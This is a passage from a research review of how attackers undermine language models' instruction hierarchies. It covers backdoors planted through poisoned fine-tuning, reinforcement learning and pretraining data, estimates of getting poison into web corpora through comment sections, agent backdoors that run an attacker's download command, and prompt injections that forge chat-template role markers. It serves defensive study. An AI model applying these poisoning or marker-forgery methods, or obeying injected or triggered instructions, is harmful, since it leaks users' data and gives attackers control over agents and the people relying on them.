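The last result is encouraging because clean hierarchy training can remove most of a weak exception without ever including the trigger. On this model and task, an exception needs somewhere between 100 and 500 poisoned examples to survive StruQ. Even 500 would be easy to hide in an uploaded dataset, and a crowd worker could plausibly write that many.

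We can't assume that 0.1% is a safe level for datasets of every size. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, as experiments on pretraining suggest. If so, 500 examples might also be enough in a dataset of a million, where they would make up only 0.05%.

All these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and from the earlier hierarchy methods, StruQ and SecAlign. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with SecPO or with a large commercial model. SecPO's adversarial training would help if its attacker model wrote the trigger, but that is very unlikely for an arbitrary phrase. In these experiments, the developer taught the hierarchy after the model was poisoned, which gave the defence a chance to correct the damage. Hierarchy training would not have that chance if the poison were added afterwards.

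### Weakening the hierarchy without a trigger

Besides planting a secret trigger for one attacker to use, poisoned data can make a model more likely to follow anyone's injections. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, called PoisonedAlign. Each poisoned example joins two ordinary tasks with text that attackers already use, such as a false claim that the first task is finished and an order to ignore earlier instructions. In preference training, the example marks the answer to the second task as better than the answer to the first. The model learns to follow the general pattern of an injection, so the attack doesn't depend on a fixed phrase.

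Shao and colleagues trained models on 1,000 examples from a public preference dataset, with and without 100 added poisoned ones. They then tested the models with a common handwritten injection on 49 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's task. On the strict score, an attack counts only if the model does the attacker's task and not the user's. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.37 after clean training and 0.70 after poisoned training.

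That was the largest effect on any of the four open models. With the same dataset, the increase was 0.26 for Gemma-7B, 0.08 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for Falcon-7B. Shao and colleagues suspect that models that are better at following instructions in general are easier to corrupt this way. Poisoned supervised fine-tuning also raised the score of GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, by 0.17 to 0.20. Poisoning with one kind of injection also made Llama-3 more vulnerable to other kinds.

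PoisonedAlign barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and maths, but ordinary prompt injection tests before and after training would expose it. It should also be easier to repair than a triggered exception, because clean hierarchy examples contain the same sort of injection as the poison and teach the opposite response, so the model would hardly have to generalise. The ease of repair is a prediction, since Shao and colleagues did not test defences designed for prompt injection. Their models had no hierarchy training beyond whatever the developers had given them, and a score of 0.37 after clean training leaves a lot of room for improvement even without poison.

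### Poisoning the defence's own training data

Nobody appears to have published a test that poisons the examples that teach the hierarchy. The closest experiment poisoned a classifier, a separate model that labels incoming prompts as injections or as harmless. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model for this job on 546 clean examples, then repeated the training with 25 added injections that contained a trigger and were labeled "benign". Both classifiers were right on 95.7% of ordinary test prompts, but the poisoned one missed every injection that contained the trigger.

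With ten poisoned examples, the attack almost never worked. In repeated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time with 15 examples, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. Against a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, it succeeded 58% of the time with only five examples. This is a single comparison within one family of models, but it does not support the hope that larger models will be harder to poison.

Lelle assumes an attacker who trains and publishes the classifier. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) show how an outsider could reach a defence's training data. They studied Rapid Response, a method Anthropic has adopted in some of its safeguards to deal with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When a jailbreak gets past a classifier, another model writes variations on it, and the developer adds them to the classifier's training data. Huang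 and colleagues hid a prompt injection inside a jailbreak, which made the model writing the variations produce examples of the attacker's choosing instead. In their simulation, 18 such jailbreaks were enough to poison 1% of the 6,000 training examples.

They used this access to make the classifier miss jailbreaks about a chosen topic, although they could add only examples labelled unsafe. They took harmless texts about the topic, removed every mention of it, and added the edited texts as unsafe examples. The topic then appeared only in safe texts, so the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of safety. With 1% of the training data poisoned, up to 96% of harmful prompts that mentioned the topic got past the classifier. The poisoned examples never mention the topic, so searching them for this trigger would find nothing.

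These results concern classifiers that choose between two labels, and a model that has to decide whose instructions to follow may be harder to poison. Still, the results suggest that developers should be careful about training a hierarchy on real injections collected from users. IH-Challenge and SecPO use a model the developer controls to write the attacks, so attackers can't poison the training data this way.

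SecAlign may also have some accidental protection, because it takes its injections and their bad responses from an ordinary dataset. If someone had poisoned that dataset, some of the triggered instructions would end up as injections that the model learns to ignore. At a poisoning rate of 2%, about 400 of 20,000 hierarchy examples could contain one. An attacker would have to tamper with the finished pairs to teach the model to follow injections instead. With IH-Challenge, the obvious target would be the programs that grade the responses. Few outsiders have access to the pairs or the grading programs, but an employee or a data supplier might.

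### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is open to poisoning too. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used about 200 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their backdoor switches off refusals and does not concern which source a model obeys.

Reinforcement learning on clean data can also strengthen a backdoor from an earlier stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned supervised fine-tuning data so that a trigger would make the model send the user's question to the attacker's server. After fine-tuning, the behaviour was so rare that a test would probably miss it. They then used reinforcement learning on clean questions. Because the server returned correct answers, the few attempts in which the model called it tended to score well, and training made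 these calls more common.

On new questions containing the trigger, the share of server calls rose from about 1% to about 30% for Qwen3-8B and from almost nothing to about 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Without the trigger, the rates stayed at 0% and about 7%. However, in a version of the attack without a trigger, reinforcement learning did not amplify the behaviour when the poisoning rate was only 2%. The trigger also has to occur in the reinforcement learning data, so the attacker must guess a phrase that is common there.

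As Lai and colleagues point out, this kind of training strengthens only behaviour that earns a higher reward. In hierarchy training like IH-Challenge, obeying an injection earns a lower reward because the model fails the task. If the trigger came up during such training, the exception would reduce the model's reward and should fade. If it never came up, the exception would earn neither reward nor penalty, and the developer would again have to hope that the training generalises.

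Training a model for other skills can reward it for obeying the wrong source. In another of their experiments, the attacker's server returned the correct answer along with a prompt injection, an instruction to copy a product recommendation. The poisoned Qwen model copied the recommendation and was still rewarded, because the training program checked only the answer. By the end of training, the model recommended the attacker's brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about 3D printers, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the text and said it looked like an attempt to advertise. The experiment measured the spread of only one recommendation, so it is unclear whether the Qwen model also became more willing to obey other text from tools.

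An attacker may be able to poison fine-tuning data just by planting text on a web page, without touching the dataset or running a server. Developers often train a cheaper "student" agent on recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent as it browses the web and uses tools. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) placed a trigger and a prompt injection in the pages and tool results that a teacher would read. The teacher followed the injection, and its mistakes became training examples for the student. In a simulated online shop, this poisoned 200 of about 4,000 recordings. Across their experiments, which also included attackers who supplied the poisoned recordings directly, backdoored agents leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when they met the trigger. Later reinforcement learning made such an agent better at its ordinary tasks but did not remove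 the backdoor. A prompt injection that fools the teacher can therefore create a lasting exception to the student's privilege hierarchy.

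## Can text planted on the web create such an exception through pretraining?

Pretraining data is usually easier for an outsider to influence than fine-tuning data. But developers discard most of what their crawlers collect, and an attacker's text makes up a tiny part of what remains. The model then goes through several rounds of clean post-training, which may erase what it learned from that text. Researchers have mostly studied these obstacles one at a time and on small models.

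### Getting a comment into the corpus

Earlier work focused on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to appear in its regular public snapshots. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines comment sections as a way to poison the rest, since they appear all over the web and often accept posts from strangers.

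Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies 97% of Dolma 3's documents, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Next, they replaced real comments in archived pages with their own questions and answers, about 38 words each. They then ran a standard program that extracts a page's main text and drops menus and other clutter, and it kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they put the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter 40.4% of those, and a quality filter 47.1% of the remainder, which comes to 5.5% overall. The chance that an attempt on a random page puts a comment into the corpus is therefore

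0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Suppose an attacker wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor in an earlier experiment. The attacker would have to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages, which is feasible with software that posts comments automatically. Most of the failures would be on pages with no comment section. The software could skip those, and the attacker would then need to post only about 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments.

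Other parts of the estimate may overstate the attacker's chances. It counts every page with comments as open to strangers, but in the paper's breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages had a form that works without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of attempts needed would rise to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also block some comments. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test copies of WordPress, the most common platform, to avoid harming real sites. They also sampled pages that a crawler had already collected, whereas an attacker has to guess which pages the next crawl will reach.

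The wording of the comment seems to matter little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Having a language model repeatedly revise the comments to get past the filters did not significantly improve their survival. This makes sense because the filters judge whole pages, so a short comment under a good article benefits from the article's quality. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because browsers load adverts only after the page itself.

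### How many documents a backdoor needs

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Until then, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

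To test this, the team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack worked if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict.

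The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor with a different behaviour, which made the model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. They had too few runs to explain this variation.

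The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Adding clean examples may therefore do little to dilute a planted exception to the hierarchy. But the number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a hidden tool call into a model, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack needed at least 750.

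Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, because any nonsense counts as success. An exception to the privilege hierarchy probably takes more examples, because the model has to carry out whatever instruction comes with the trigger. The experiment also stopped at pretraining, so it didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training.

The 190,000 attempts would get 250 comments into a corpus, but that may be well short of a working backdoor. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a 38-word comment has perhaps 50. Long strings of random tokens might also fail the quality filter, and they rarely survive if the developer has a model rephrase web pages before training.

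### What theory predicts

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 help explain why a tiny share of poison can matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied damage to a model's ordinary performance. If ε is the poisoned share of the data and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, their experiments roughly fit

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

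where C and the exponent a depend on the model and how long it has trained.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, although a simple argument implies that a should be 2. The argument assumes that clean training ends near a smooth minimum of the loss, and that a little poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε. Near such a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so ten times less poison would do a hundred times less damage. At least one of the argument's assumptions must fail for real models.

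The paper's explanation is that the data have heavy tails, meaning that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Its mathematical model is a linear regression that limits the influence of extreme examples. A high limit keeps more of the useful information but also gives poison more influence, so the best limit depends on ε. Let q describe the tail, with a larger q meaning fewer extremes. At the best limit, the damage grows as

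ε^(q/(q+2)) if each feature has few clean examples, and

ε^(2−2/q) if each feature has plenty.

For q = 2, the exponent is 1/2 when clean examples are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful, so reducing the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold in the first case but a hundredfold in the second. A single poisoned example can dominate the feature it affects when there is little clean data to outweigh it, whereas plentiful clean data dilutes the poison in every feature.

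The scarce-data case studied by Halder and colleagues suggests why the number of poisoned documents could matter more than their share of the training data. An invented trigger never appears in clean text, so adding clean text adds no examples to outweigh the poisoned ones. This argument goes beyond what they proved, because they did not model backdoors. They also caution that the link between their regression and real language models rests on assumptions that nobody has yet established.

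Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, did model a backdoor, in a classifier small enough to solve exactly. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and gives those examples the wrong label. In a linear classifier, training tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input lies a distance α in that direction, so the trigger's total effect is proportional to πα². If the classifier can also learn a new feature, as modern networks do, it develops a detector for the trigger whose effect is proportional to πα⁴. Keeping the effect constant as π shrinks requires

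α ∝ π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier, and

α ∝ π^(−1/4) for the one that learns a feature.

With 10,000 times less poison, the linear classifier needs a trigger 100 times as strong, while the other classifier needs one only 10 times as strong. Tests on artificial data and three image datasets showed scaling close to this. Accuracy on clean inputs falls only in proportion to π², so a developer checking ordinary performance would notice almost nothing.

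Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant count of poisoned documents in language models. The theory makes that result less surprising but doesn't imply it, because the required trigger strength still rises as the poisoned share falls. Between the smallest and largest models in the gibberish experiment, the share fell about 22-fold. Under the theory, the largest model should have needed a trigger about twice as strong, yet the same trigger worked in both. It's also unclear what "strength" would mean for a phrase in a document.

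### What lasts through post-training

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist in a finished chatbot. The team pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of the four attacks still had measurable effects after this training. One made models produce gibberish, another made them repeat the prompt, and the third made them favor a particular product or false fact. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The fourth attack, which was meant to switch off refusals, failed, although its trigger often made the models incoherent.

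The attack that makes a model repeat its prompt comes closest to breaking a privilege hierarchy, because the prompt may include a confidential system message. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten attack did from clean models. The test prompts were ordinary tasks, though, with no instruction to keep the prompt secret.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the poison as imitation chats in five public formats, using ordinary characters for the role markers. The finished chatbots used a different format with real reserved tokens, but still showed the planted behaviour. Planted web text can therefore change what a model does after real reserved tokens, even if outsiders can't produce those tokens themselves.

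A chatbot that repeats its prompt or writes nonsense does limited harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant an action in an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appears, the agent is meant to run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's server. The command is fixed, but the attacker can replace the program at any time, so a single memorised command can give them as much control as an exception that makes the model obey arbitrary instructions.

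The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. Post-training used no poisoned data. It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples of general chat, command-line work and safe responses, followed by DPO on safety preferences. The last stage trained the models on 200 command-line tasks with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones.

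The attacker in this scenario does not know the chat template, so Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is an imitation chat in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. They wrote the demonstrations in 32 public chat formats, leaving out the one the finished agent would use. A declaration states the rule as a fact in an ordinary document, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change, so it needs no chat format. For example, it might mention in passing that a certain folder now requires a certain setup command.

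Declarations worked much better than demonstrations. In the largest model, with the more successful of two triggers, the attack using declarations succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the one using demonstrations. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which clean chats can overwrite, while declarations teach a belief that clean chats never contradict, but they have not tested this explanation directly. The trigger is missing from the clean data in both cases, so its absence can't by itself explain the difference. Declarations are also harder for a developer to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

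Supervised fine-tuning exposed the backdoor more than it removed it. In the largest model, with declarations and the more successful trigger, the average success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Before that stage, the model could not use the chat format or act as an agent, so testing could reveal little of what it had learned. DPO and GRPO then had almost no further effect.

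### When the trigger is in the user's own request

The two triggers reach the agent in different ways. One is a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. In the tests, it appeared in a short extract from a log, support ticket or chat, added below an unrelated request. The other is an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. If the company already uses such paths, its employees will type the trigger themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything.

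The table shows results for declarations at 0.1% poison, after all post-training. Pass@32, the researchers' main score, is the share of prompts where the attacker succeeds, meaning that at least one of the agent's 32 tries contains the command. The single-try rate is the share of all tries that contain the command.

| Model size | File path, Pass@32 | File path, single try | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, single try |
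|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Pass@32 is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can reach many users or try repeatedly, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor works on a single try. In the largest model, the rare string worked on only 1.8% of single tries. If those successes were spread evenly across the prompts, Pass@32 would be roughly 40%, but it was 10.5%. Most of the successes must therefore come from a small group of prompts, so an attacker would gain more by reaching different users than by repeating the same attack on one.

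Clean models never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. Poisoned models almost never produced it without the trigger, at most 0.06% of the time in the agents' tests. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. The file-path trigger worked even on paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths.

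The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the requests also differed. In the file-path tests, users asked the agent to set something up, in one example with a remote setup script, so downloading and running a program already fitted the request. For the rare-string tests, the researchers had removed tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. Their trigger-free tests did not include setup requests with other paths, so part of the 92.7% may reflect the kind of request and not the path alone.

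Even so, the file-path attack exposes a limit of any privilege hierarchy. Suppose an employee asks an agent to configure some servers and gives the path of a settings file. The employee is entitled to ask this, the system message doesn't forbid it, and the agent has read no email or web page. The dangerous command comes from an association in the model's weights. A hierarchy determines which source the model should follow when sources conflict, but here no lower-ranked input conflicts with a higher one. A model that ranked its inputs perfectly could still run the command. Limits on which commands the agent may run could stop it, because they apply regardless of why the model chose the command.

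The rare string is closer to an exception to the hierarchy, because text with no authority makes the agent do something its user never asked for. StruQ and SecAlign train models to ignore instructions in data, but the string is meaningless and contains no instruction, so that training might not stop it from triggering a memorised action.

None of the pretraining experiments described here included hierarchy training, so they don't show whether a planted exception would survive it. In the fine-tuning experiments, StruQ removed most of a weakly planted exception. The rare-string backdoor is weaker still, so hierarchy training might remove most of it too. That seems less likely for the file path, because hierarchy training isn't designed to penalise a model for acting on a legitimate request.

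### How much poison an agent needs

In the main experiments, 0.1% poison meant about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. If every document had to enter through a comment section at the 0.13% rate, the attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages. An attacker could also publish the documents on their own websites, but we can't infer from the estimate for comments how many of those would pass the filters.

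Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts with the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model. With 50,000 documents, or 0.01% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on 0.8% of prompts by the Pass@32 measure. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, it succeeded on 1.4% (14 of 1,000 prompts), compared with none when the trigger was absent. On single tries, the success rate with 2,500 documents was 0.07%. More poison should not make the attack weaker, and the researchers attribute this result to chance, since they trained only one model at each poisoning rate. The backdoor was still detectable with 2,500 documents, but it was far from reliable.

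With 250 documents, the number that reliably produced gibberish, the attack never worked after post-training in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger tested. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because success could still depend on the number of documents. An action that has to last through post-training may just need more of them than gibberish measured straight after pretraining.

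The risk to commercial models depends heavily on whether the required number of documents stays constant as the corpus grows. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 50 million documents of this length, which few attackers could plant. If 500,000 were enough for a corpus of any size, a well-funded attacker might be able to plant them.

### Are larger models harder to poison?

The agent experiments suggest that larger models are easier to poison. With file paths and 0.1% poison, Pass@32 was 13.1% for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest. But among the models Graf and colleagues trained themselves, the larger ones kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning.

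The researchers planted preferences between rival companies, such as Citroën over Renault, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison consisted of questions and answers favouring one of the two companies. They then tested which of two statements, differing only in the company favoured, each model rated as more probable. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the smallest model rated the statement favouring the planted company as more probable 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the largest 19.0 points more often. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the increase fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model, about 40% of the original effect, and to 2.6 points in the largest, about 14%.

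| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Planted behaviour | Run a command when a trigger appears | Prefer one company, with no trigger |
| Form of the poison | Statements in ordinary documents | Questions and answers |
| Pretraining text | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
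| Clean post-training | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Measure | Prompts where any of 32 tries contains the command | Increase in how often the model favours the planted company |
| Smallest to largest model, 0.1% poison | 13.1% to 92.7% | 7.4 to 2.6 points |

Pass@32 exaggerates the absolute numbers, but it does not explain the disagreement, because the single-try rate in the agent experiments also rose with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. Different amounts of poison don't explain it either. In the company experiments, the corpora were larger for larger models, so the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poison as the smallest and still retained less of its effect.

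A better explanation is that only one of the behaviours depends on a trigger. A preference between companies has no trigger, so it shows up in answers to ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on ordinary chats can change those answers. A larger model may learn more from the same chats, including how to give a balanced comparison. Clean chats are much less likely to affect a response that depends on a particular trigger. If this is right, being larger helps a model unlearn behaviours that its clean training covers but does little to remove a hidden exception. This remains a guess because nobody has yet tested both behaviours in the same models.

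The form of the poison probably matters too. The questions and answers about companies resemble the demonstrations in the agent experiments, which also had little effect after post-training. But form alone can't explain why the two trends run in opposite directions, because the demonstrations worked slightly better in the largest agent than in the smaller ones.

Before fine-tuning, the two studies partly agree. With only 0.001% poison, the planted preference increased by 3.0 points in the smallest company model and 11.2 points in the largest. In this experiment, larger models seem to learn more from a small dose of poison. The studies disagree about how much larger models keep after fine-tuning. Other results on model size are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that repeats the prompt, but saw no clear effect of size on their other attacks.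 In the gibberish experiment, size made almost no difference.

Even the trend in the agent experiments may not apply to a real attacker. All three sizes of agent read the same amount of text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more. In a few additional runs, the researchers kept the poison at 50,000 documents and used a larger corpus for each larger model. The rare string succeeded on 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Each figure comes from a single model, and success rates varied widely between repeated runs of the main experiment, so these results don't show whether a larger model trained on more text would be safer or more vulnerable to a fixed number of planted pages.

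## Can an attacker forge the tokens that mark authority?

Data poisoning changes what a model learns about its role markers. An attacker who can't influence the training data may still be able to write the markers into an email or a web page, so that the model treats the text after them as a message from the user or the system.

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much forged role markers help an attacker. It started from a standard injection, which orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then makes the attacker's request. It then wrapped the order in system-message markers and the request in user-message markers. Across six open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), the forged markers raised the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from about 5% to 32%. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool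 after reading one poisoned tool result, the average went up from about 15% to 46%.

The effect varied a lot between models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% against gpt-oss-120b and from 1.0% to 17.2% against Llama 4 Maverick. On InjecAgent, the rate against Grok-2 hardly changed, possibly because its template puts only a light separator between messages, which leaves little to forge.

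An attacker can also use forged markers to fit an invented conversation into one tool result. Chang and colleagues tested conversations in which an imaginary user and assistant talk for seven turns and agree that the attacker's request is a necessary step. This attack succeeded 80.5% of the time against a large Qwen3 model on AgentDojo, compared with 60.9% when the same conversation used plain-word labels instead of forged markers.

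The attacker doesn't have to know the target's exact template. On AgentDojo, markers from gpt-oss raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o, whose template is secret, from 6.4% to 40.1%. No borrowed template got above 10.3% against Gemini 2.5 Pro on that benchmark, but on InjecAgent, markers from Qwen3 raised the success rate against Gemini from 1.4% to 27.4%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current commercial models.

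A forged marker could work because of its characters or because of the token they become. To separate these explanations, Chang and colleagues spelled the markers with look-alike characters from other alphabets. The attack's success rate against Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as with no markers. This suggests that the tokens matter, but the substitution also changed the characters, so it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

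### The same characters as one token or several

As in the Phi-3 example earlier, the opening marker in Qwen3's chat template can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, even inside a tool result. The server's tokenizer determines which tokens the attacker's characters become. Both versions decode to identical text, so a person reading the request or the server's log can't tell them apart.

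Hugging Face has an option to split such markers into ordinary tokens, but it is off by default. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six markers in vLLM, a common program for serving models. vLLM turned all six into reserved tokens, in both user messages and tool results.

They then measured how much the reserved token helps an attacker. Their forged block closes the tool result, opens a system message that contains the attacker's instruction, and reopens a user message. They gave each model the same block in both encodings.

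A direct comparison would not be quite fair, because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, and an unusual sequence of tokens might change the model's behaviour by itself. Zhan and colleagues therefore built a matched control. It keeps the reserved markers but breaks up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt has as many tokens as the split version. All the versions decode to the same text. The gap is

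Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split),

where ASR is the attack success rate. A gap of zero would mean that only the characters matter.

The table shows results on 400 InjecAgent cases for each model and goal, averaged over three to five runs. In the plain-word column, labels such as "System" replace the markers in the same injection.

| Model | Attacker's goal | Plain-word labels | Split markers | Reserved markers (matched) | Gap in points |
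|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 58.6 |
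| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 39.3 |

On three of the four model families, encoding the markers as ordinary text lowers attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points. The extra tokens explain almost none of this drop, since the matched control never differs from the undisturbed attack by more than 1.7 points. On Llama-3.1, attacks with split markers succeed less often than attacks with plain words, so a forged marker that isn't encoded as a reserved token makes the attack less effective there.

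The gaps are smaller in AgentDojo's longer tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B, partly because the attack succeeds less often there to begin with. They can still be large within a single type of task, such as travel, where splitting the markers cut the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B from 30.2% to 4.7%.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It tested five models with an injected instruction, placed in a user message, to print a code. The bare instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time. Putting it in a forged user message raised the success rate to 92.8% when the markers were ordinary text and 99.9% when they were reserved tokens. By this measure, imitating the markers in ordinary text added about 30 percentage points, and using the reserved tokens added only about 7 more.

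The reserved token mattered far more once the system message warned that the user's text was only data. The bare instruction then worked 4.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and never on Ministral-3-8B. The forged message still worked 98.3% and 99.0% of the time, respectively, with reserved tokens, and 50.0% and 23.3% with ordinary tokens. Printing a code is also a much milder request than the harmful tool calls in InjecAgent. Models probably follow harmless instructions readily, so the reserved token matters when they would otherwise not follow the instruction. This can't be true of every model, because gpt-oss-20b followed nearly every injection with or without the warning.

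### Why the gap is small on Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B can recognise a forged message from its characters. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised only the first letter of each split marker, the attack's success rate on harmful actions fell by 39 points for Qwen3-8B. The same edit changed the other models' rates by less than 10 points.

The recognition seems to depend on reasoning. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before acting, but a template setting can turn this off. With reasoning off, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved markers rose slightly, widening the gap from 8 points to 50. In most of the failures, the model made no tool call, so it had stopped acting on the injection but had not returned to the user's task.

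A reserved marker works on this model immediately, while a marker in ordinary text works only after the model reasons. Reasoning helped the attacker here, which undercuts the hope that more of it will protect a model. Qwen3-32B showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with a gap of 34.7 points without reasoning and 17.6 with it.

The gap on Qwen3-8B also depends on the forged block. With one alternative block, the gap disappeared because every version succeeded about 94% of the time. With another, it was 18.8 points. On Llama-3.1, the same two blocks gave gaps of 55 and 62 points.

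Deng and colleagues had earlier compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and found no effect. They forced the model to begin a tool call, then measured the probability it assigned to the attacker's tool. It fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. In the cases they selected, this probability was already so close to 100% that splitting the markers could barely lower it. Zhan and colleagues reproduced the tiny shift on their own data, although splitting the markers the same way reduced the rate of completed attacks by 54 points.

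### Where the authority is stored

A model uses each token's number only to look up a vector, a long list of values learned in training, and then computes with that vector. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a marker's authority comes from its vector by replacing the vector and leaving every other token in place.

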